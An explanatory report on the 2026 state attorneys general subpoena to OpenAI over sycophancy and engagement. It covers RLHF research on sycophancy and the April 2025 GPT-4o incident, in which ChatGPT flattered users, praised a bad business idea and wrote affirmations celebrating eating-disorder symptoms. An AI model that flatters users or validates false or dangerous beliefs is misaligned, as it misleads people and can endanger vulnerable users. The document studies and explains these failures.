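# Sycophancy and user engagement in the state attorneys general's 2026 subpoena to OpenAI

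## What the subpoena asked for and what is publicly known

On June 12, 2026, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James served a subpoena on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on behalf of a coalition of state attorneys general. The coalition was investigating OpenAI's business practices and how its products affect users. Among other things, it requested documents on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on how OpenAI engages and retains users.

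The Wall Street Journal broke the story the same day and gave the fullest list of subjects, which Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quoted. It has seven entries:

- advertising
- user engagement and retention
- the handling of consumers' data, including data about their health
- activities that involve minors and older people
- deep learning models, the layered neural networks on which ChatGPT runs
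- model sycophancy
- company policies

A demand this broad could support a case about privacy or advertising as easily as one about the chatbot's manner, and sycophancy may turn out to be a small part of it. The list has separate entries for engagement and sycophancy and does not connect them, though many readers will suspect that the coalition thinks OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to hold people's attention.

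### The legal terms

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies under the state's consumer-protection law. The core of that law is usually a UDAP statute, which bans unfair or deceptive acts and practices in trade. A company can violate such a statute by misleading customers about its product or, in many states, by treating them in a way the law counts as unfair, even if nobody lied to them.

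An investigative subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony that an attorney general can issue before any lawsuit. The company must comply, negotiate a narrower request or persuade a court to limit or cancel it. The subpoena is meant to help the attorney general find out whether anyone broke the law, so issuing one doesn't mean the office has concluded that someone did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) described the June subpoena as a step to gather information, not a formal accusation.

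In a multistate investigation, several attorneys general share the work and the evidence, but each keeps the power to sue. Members can settle as a group, go to court separately or drop out. Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on June 1, would not have prevented the state from joining the coalition, though nobody has confirmed that Florida is a member. Joint action by the states can be expensive for a company. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety that covered claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

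It is not publicly known which statutes James's office relied on. In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer who writes as theinnovationattorney places the demand under state laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP). That is probably right, since those laws are the usual basis for this kind of inquiry and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on their consumer-protection statutes. The coalition has not confirmed it.

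### Sycophancy, engagement and retention

A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The word became familiar outside research after April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it behaved this way. In coverage of the subpoena, Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, defined sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or safe. *OpenAI faces multistate regulatory probe and Florida lawsuit* defines it more broadly, to include replies that match the user's emotional state instead of being accurate and logically sound.

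Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is about to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant and asks, "Isn't that a great idea?" A sycophantic reply congratulates him on backing his family and trusting his instincts. A better reply asks how much of his savings is at stake and whether he has seen the accounts, and warns him that he could lose it all. It can be just as warm. The sycophantic reply pleases him by leaving out the sober view of the risk that he needs.

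Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product. Here, that means how many messages the man sends that evening and how many evenings a week he uses ChatGPT. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a day or a week. If 100 people first try ChatGPT on a Monday and 70 of them open it again the following Monday, one-week retention for that group is 70 percent.

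Neither number measures whether the advice was good. The man may come back because ChatGPT flattered him or because it talked him out of a bad investment, and he counts the same either way. To tell those cases apart, an investigator needs the company's experiments and internal messages, which outsiders can seldom get without a subpoena.

The coalition's definition of sycophancy is unknown. The phrase "model sycophancy" may come from the subpoena or be the Journal's shorthand for a longer request. A request limited to documents about replies that encourage self-harm, for example, would cover far fewer documents than one for everything OpenAI has written about an agreeable tone.

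### How firm the reporting is

The Journal's story cited "people familiar with the matter", and the paper also viewed the subpoena, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026), which carried a summary by the Turkish agency Anadolu. The Journal's parent company, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI, according to the same summary.

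Reuters then found partial confirmation of its own. In a first version that evening, Méndez (2026), in *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports*, could not yet verify the Journal's account. About an hour and a half later Méndez and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, had an unnamed source, who said that New York's attorney general had sent the subpoena and who described nearly the same subjects. Sycophancy was missing. I would be wrong to read much into

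 that gap, since a source talking to a reporter may easily leave an item out, and the Journal had the document in hand. Still, the Journal's reading of the subpoena is the only first-hand public evidence that sycophancy is in it. Tom's Hardware and Bernama both took the item from the Journal, so their lists add no independent support.

OpenAI confirmed on a Saturday that it had received the subpoena the day before, according to a New York Times story summarized in ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. A spokesperson had said that Friday that the company was cooperating, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported. The ABA Journal summary mentions user data, the safety of minors and advertising "among other practices", but not sycophancy.

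The Associated Press emailed a dozen of the attorneys general that Saturday to ask for details and had received no reply when it published *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

The size of the coalition is less certain than many headlines suggest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) gives the number in its title, and Harvey and Tom's Hardware repeat it. Reuters gave no number, Condon wrote of "several states", and the opening of the Journal's story, as Goddard quoted it, refers only to "a coalition". Bernama's summary links the 42 to a letter that attorneys general sent to OpenAI and its competitors in December 2025. A release from the Connecticut Attorney General lists 42 signers of that letter, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. All the signers may have gone on to back the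 subpoena, or someone may have carried the number over from the letter, but published sources do not settle the question.

Accounts of who leads the investigation differ too. The New York Times put New York and Colorado among the leading states, while ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* names New York and California. The Times is the stronger source, and California's name is also absent from the December letter. If California does help lead the investigation, the coalition includes at least one state that did not sign the letter.

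As of early December 2026, neither an official list of members nor the text of the subpoena appears to have been published. The public also does not know how far back the requests go, when OpenAI's answers were due, or what the company has handed over.

Later state actions against OpenAI are easy to confuse with the June inquiry. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company, by an experimental OpenAI model. California sued in November and accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that those investigations and their subpoenas also concern hacking. The eight lawsuits filed on October 14 are closer to the June inquiry because they concern harm to children and deception of adults. However, each state filed its own suit in state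 court, and Levy's account of the suits does not mention the June subpoena.

### OpenAI's first response

In a general statement, OpenAI said that it works to bring the benefits of AI to people safely, takes the attorneys general's concerns "seriously" and intends to "engage constructively" with their offices. In the longer version that Condon quoted, the company cited a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and people in difficult situations, with safeguards that direct them to real-world help. It also listed age prediction, parental tools and a ban on advertising aimed at children.

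The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not say when it had introduced the safeguards or how they work, and declined to identify the states involved or the specific topics. The passages that news outlets quoted deal with children and people in distress, and contain nothing on sycophancy, engagement or retention. By Monday, June 15, OpenAI's position had changed little. Miller (2026), in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*, reported that the company confirmed it was working with the state offices and again cited newer safeguards.

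The subpoena arrived four days after OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). The company has since delayed the offering to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

### Why sycophancy is on the list

No published source gives the coalition's reasons for including sycophancy. They have to be inferred from what attorneys general have written elsewhere, which is an imperfect guide because the coalition's membership is uncertain. New York and Colorado, the two states the Times named, both signed the December 2025 letter, whose signers demanded safeguards to protect vulnerable users from harmful chatbot interactions.

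The October lawsuits allege a link between sycophancy and engagement that the June list leaves unspecified. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. Five of the eight states that sued (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had not.

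A complaint from Iowa is weak evidence of what James's staff had in mind four months earlier, but it shows a theory that some state lawyers were willing to argue in court. That theory depends on facts that OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute: how the company trained ChatGPT to answer, what it measured when it tested new versions, and what its staff knew about how agreeable answers affected people's use of ChatGPT.

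## How training on user approval makes a chatbot agree too much

A chatbot like ChatGPT starts as a language model that learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on sample conversations that pair requests with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows, and trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. Most explanations of sycophancy start with RLHF.

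### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF needs data on what people like. Paid workers, or sometimes users, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. People can't do this for every answer a chatbot will give, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model, or preference model, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

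The Bradley-Terry formula of 1952 is the usual link between those numbers and people's choices. In slightly simplified notation, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give it as:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A. P(A beats B) is the predicted chance that a person picks A over B. The function σ turns the difference in scores, t, into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A leads by one point and about 88 percent if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

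The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If people pick the answer that agrees with the user in 60 percent of comparisons, that answer scores about 0.4 points higher, whatever their reasons were.

In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Shapira and colleagues use β for how strongly this training favors high scores. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small difference in scores can therefore cause a large change in behavior.

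In a hypothetical example, a chatbot endorses a user's mistaken belief in 20 percent of its replies before RLHF, and every agreeing answer has the 0.4-point lead from above. With β at 1, the share rises to about 27 percent. With β at 5, it rises to roughly two thirds, although the raters favored agreement by only 60 to 40.

The same arithmetic reduces sycophancy when raters favor corrections, so the outcome depends largely on how often the reward favors agreement. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy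 on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

Raters may pick an agreeable answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They did not test this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

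### When thumbs-up data outweighs quality

A developer can combine several signals into one reward, and then their relative weight matters. Return to the man who wants to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on a quality signal and 0.3 on thumbs-up data. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on thumbs-up data. If w is the weight on thumbs-up data and 1 − w the weight on quality, the totals are:

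- candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w
- flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal when 0.3 = 0.9w, which makes w one third.

| Weight on thumbs-up data | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Above one third, training favors the flattering answer, even though the quality signal still ranks the candid one first. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot. Real training is messier, since a model chooses among countless answers and the signals are noisy, but OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 GPT-4o update also cites too much weight on short-term feedback.

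### The 2023 study that attorneys general cite

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this effect in real assistants and preference data. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced, so their figures are better evidence about the mechanism than about ChatGPT in 2026.

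In the first of the four tests, the user asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a solution to a math problem. The assistants were more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. In the second, the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. In the third, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer along with the question. This reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent, affecting Llama 2 the most and GPT-4 the least. In the fourth, the user credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often accepted the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

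Sharma and colleagues then analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always at the top, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The data favored agreement only modestly, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

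When the study tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, the model scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95 percent of the time. That figure needs two qualifications. The plain correction did not explain why the user was wrong, and each sycophantic answer was the one, out of 4,096 attempts, that a similar reward model scored highest. The sycophantic answer usually lost to fuller corrections that gave reasons, but it won 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the fuller corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

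Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' errors as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from another model, two of the three forms of sycophancy they tracked declined. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so they suspected that earlier stages of training contribute to the problem.

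### Sycophancy about people and their conduct

Most of these tests depend on a right answer, but many people ask chatbots about quarrels, relationships and plans, where there may not be one. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the problem in such conversations social sycophancy and define it as excessive protection of a person's "face", the image of themselves that they want others to accept. A chatbot can do this by validating the person's feelings, avoiding clear guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

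Researchers compared 11 models with human advice-givers on 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user in 72 percent of replies, against 22 percent for the humans, and avoided direct guidance in 84 percent, against 21 percent. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided the poster was at fault. On these posts, the models were more protective of the poster than people were, by an average of 46 percentage points.

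Reddit users can be needlessly harsh, and vague advice is sometimes just polite, so Cheng and colleagues added a test that does not depend on Reddit users' standards. They presented each of 1,591 conflicts twice, once as told by the person Reddit users had judged not to be in the wrong and once from the other party's side. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 40 percent and GPT-5 in 22 percent. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. This test produced the study's most convincing result, because even a model with unusual moral views would have to pick a side. One weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the retold versions and may have made the wrongdoer sound more sympathetic.

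Preference data also slightly favors answers that validate the user. In three public datasets, 38 percent of the preferred answers to advice questions validated the user, compared with 33 percent of the rejected answers. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how often preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's premise.

### How much of the blame belongs to RLHF

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 specialists for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 88.7 percent considered preference training the primary cause of sycophancy. Later work has complicated that view.

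In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the larger jumps, 11.7 points on a test of political and philosophical opinions, came from a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

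Yang and colleagues measured the models' internal activity and found that preferred answers in the training data looked more sycophantic than rejected ones. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training, and the most sycophantic datasets were all used for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' tastes.

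These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger ones may behave differently. The argument also has a gap, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. A tendency to agree that started with human raters could have reached the small models through that text.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated two behaviors in 13 versions of open models. The first is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Every model already did this after pretraining, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's. The second is dropping a correct answer when the user objects. When the objection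 gave no reason and no alternative, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every later version dropped them more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models caved at high rates. They used stronger objections, though, which escalated from simple disagreement to invoked authority, reasons and citations. Both results can be right, but neither is evidence that everything called sycophancy has a single origin.

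A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any approval score. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on those replies. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as before or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the extra errors.

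The evidence fits the view that RLHF is one of several causes of sycophancy and can strengthen a tendency the model already has. Outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed in ChatGPT because they cannot examine copies of OpenAI's models from each stage of training. An investigator who asked only for thumbs-up data could miss sycophancy that came from the sample conversations or from instructions to sound friendly.

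### Why sycophancy is hard to measure

Agreeing with a user is often correct, as when the user believes that antibiotics do not cure colds. A chatbot can also be right to change its answer, for example when a user objects and quotes the label on the medicine bottle as evidence. Ye and colleagues describe one proposal that would count as sycophancy only the part of a shift that goes beyond what a perfectly rational reader of the same evidence would make. Determining the rational shift is hard outside of textbook questions.

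Even counting changed answers can mislead. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's push exceeds its initial lead for that answer. Suppose a user's remark reduces that lead by 2 points in each of two models. The model that started 3 points ahead keeps its answer, and the one that started 1 point ahead changes it. Only the second counts as sycophantic, although the remark affected both equally. Later training tends to make models more confident, so a released chatbot can pass such a test while giving the user's opinion as much weight as it did before that training.

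Warm replies pose a different problem because they may contain no false statement or bad advice, as when a chatbot responds kindly to a grieving person. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, experts readily labeled unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but they were close to neutral on deferential tone and softened criticism. The experts tended to disagree considerably with one another about a given behavior, although 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and objected that none of this work checks whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

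The wording of a reply may not reveal which kind of sycophancy produced it either. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds across 948 situations. A program given only the text told them apart with 57.8 percent accuracy, while the model's internal activity separated them perfectly.

Different tests can therefore rank the same products in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give up factual answers under pressure, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A company could truthfully report progress on one test while its chatbot still told both sides of a quarrel that they were right. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable facts and only five with the less obvious habit of putting a user's emotional comfort first. Most tests are also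 short. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of the rest.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to change the reward. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthfulness before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, and the answers it then picked were less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop RLHF from increasing such agreement. They have proved that this is the smallest change that works in their idealized setting, but they have not trained a chatbot with it. The method requires detecting agreement reliably and knowing which beliefs are false. If the detector is poor, the chatbot may learn to agree in wording that the detector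 misses. If the penalty also applies to endorsing true beliefs, it teaches the chatbot to contradict people who are right.

Developers can instead train on examples of the behavior they want. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers, favoring the validating one only where human advisers had also been validating. The model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did before the training and 12 points less often afterward, which may be too little validation for someone who needs comfort. Similar training to stop the model from accepting doubtful premises had almost no effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist pressure from users may also fail to revise its answers when it should.

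Other methods intervene while the model writes, without retraining it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity cut sycophancy from 96 to 25 percent in the best case, with some reduction in all 30 setups tried. That study concerns deference to an authority's claims, so the result may not carry over to personal advice. When Cheng and colleagues tried a large Llama model with a similar adjustment for truthfulness, it still cleared both parties in 62 percent of conflicts. Plain instructions are the simplest remedy but among the least predictable. GPT-4o validated users more often after it was told to be less validating where appropriate.

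Users may not welcome a successful fix for sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed experts, and three quarters of them believed that people prefer sycophantic answers. If the experts are right, a more candid chatbot could lose to its predecessor when a company compares the two by counting thumbs-up ratings.

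## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept retraining it. By the following May, it had made five major updates to the ChatGPT version, focused on personality and helpfulness. The update that reached all users on April 25, 2025 flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. This example of the training problem described above is well documented because OpenAI published two explanations by May 2 and New York Times reporters later questioned employees about the decision to launch.

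### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly and calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

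Bloomberg reported a more worrying exchange, which the education company DeepLearning.AI recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. A user pretending to have an eating disorder described welcoming hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT wrote some, including one that praised hunger as a source of renewal. It went beyond politeness and accepted the user's view of a dangerous symptom as an achievement.

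OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt alone would probably not have been enough. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had changed the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and that a prompt can only partly offset that.

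OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. In a post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that the model called people "divine and chosen" and that OpenAI's explanation avoided the problem. OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. In it, the company acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

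### How the training went wrong

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, it wrote, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its second post, OpenAI said that it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. For this update, the changes included ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence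 of a broad effect.

Changes that look harmless one by one can together lead training to favor flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original reward puts a candid answer 0.30 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.12 points toward flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 after any single change, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favor it.

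OpenAI has not published the actual weights or said what its primary signal consists of. It said it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior. The post was also an "early assessment" that repeatedly hedged with words like "may" and "likely". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several teams inside the company examined the update and concluded more firmly that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Both accounts give the same cause, but neither quantifies it.

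### What the tests showed and what they missed

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before a release, including offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts on areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality. For this update, the offline evaluations "generally looked good", including those that tested behavior. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, rather than on well-meaning users with, for example, a bad business plan.

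In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. These users seemed to like the model. That was weak reassurance, because OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that learned to flatter from such ratings will also do well in the A/B test. OpenAI conceded that the tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail.

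Staff who specialize in model behavior also spent time talking to each new model, a step the company called "vibe checks". Some reported that the April update "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, including emotional reliance and mirroring (a chatbot copying the user's attitude or manner), but had not made that work part of the checks. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Sharma and colleagues had published several in 2023, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

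OpenAI said it then had to decide whether a few experts' subjective doubts were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks, as Willison wrote on his weblog. A VentureBeat article that ISPR's *Perils of presence* reprinted put it more bluntly in its title, which accuses OpenAI of overriding its expert testers' concerns. I think Willison's version is closer to

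 the evidence in OpenAI's post. A vague sense that a model is off is a poor basis for blocking a release if testers often feel that way about models that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not said how often they do. But the company had hired these people to notice what its metrics would miss, and it had no other check for this problem.

### What the Times reported about the launch decision

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The account broadly agrees with OpenAI's posts and adds details OpenAI left out.

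Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its May post, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but did not mention that HH had made users more likely to return.

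The Times also reported a clearer warning than the one in OpenAI's post. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH seemed off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. According to the reporters, OpenAI then put performance metrics ahead of the team's concerns.

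This is hard to reconcile fully with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The team may have discussed the problem in its own channel without entering it as a formal finding, or the people who wrote the May post may have known less than the team did. The Times article places the Slack channel before the launch decision but does not give its date. The central claims are fairly strong for reporting with unnamed sources because several employees support them, but they are still recollections, given months later, of messages the public has not seen.

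### What OpenAI knew, and the question of intent

OpenAI says it had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, and its Model Spec already discouraged the behavior. It is less clear whether the people who approved HH understood that this model was sycophantic. The Slack messages and the launch discussion could show whether they did.

OpenAI's knowledge of the risk is much harder to doubt from May 2, 2025. By then it had stated publicly that approval ratings can push a model toward agreeable answers, that good A/B results can hide the problem, and that the behavior can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. It had also written that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not treated as a primary focus. If a later model was sycophantic for the same reasons, the company could not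 plausibly claim that the risk was new to it.

Neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times report describes anyone who set out to build a flattering chatbot. HH was one of many candidates, and the company chose it for its results, partly because people returned to it more often. That choice does not show that OpenAI knew they returned because of the flattery. The Times account raises that possibility, since the team had warned that HH was too eager to prolong conversations while the tests showed more people coming back. No public document shows that a decision-maker connected the warning to the test results.

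The quick withdrawal is only weak evidence against a deliberate plan, because by that weekend users were publicly mocking the product and keeping the update would have hurt OpenAI.

### The promised changes and the version OpenAI restored

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations, after conceding that it had not proactively announced this one or provided adequate notes.

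These are sensible responses to the failure OpenAI described, but the company set no level of sycophancy that would stop a release. Much still depends on OpenAI's judgment, and it misjudged the April update.

In the first post, OpenAI described a different kind of remedy, which was a plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. This should help when flattery pleases someone today but costs them money next month. It may not help someone who stays happy for a year with a chatbot that never disagrees, since long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. The company also planned to let users choose among several default personalities.

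After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March known as GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. In its public posts, OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which may well have been true compared with HH, but did not mention that it had a milder form of the same fault.

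### The sycophancy figures for GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, was the first sign that the company had acted on its promise by measuring sycophancy. OpenAI had scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward signal to train GPT-5 directly to avoid it.

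The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 in the offline test, where a lower score is better. GPT-5's fast model, which handled everyday chats, scored 0.052, about 64 percent lower, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. It was 69 percent less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75 percent less common for paid users.

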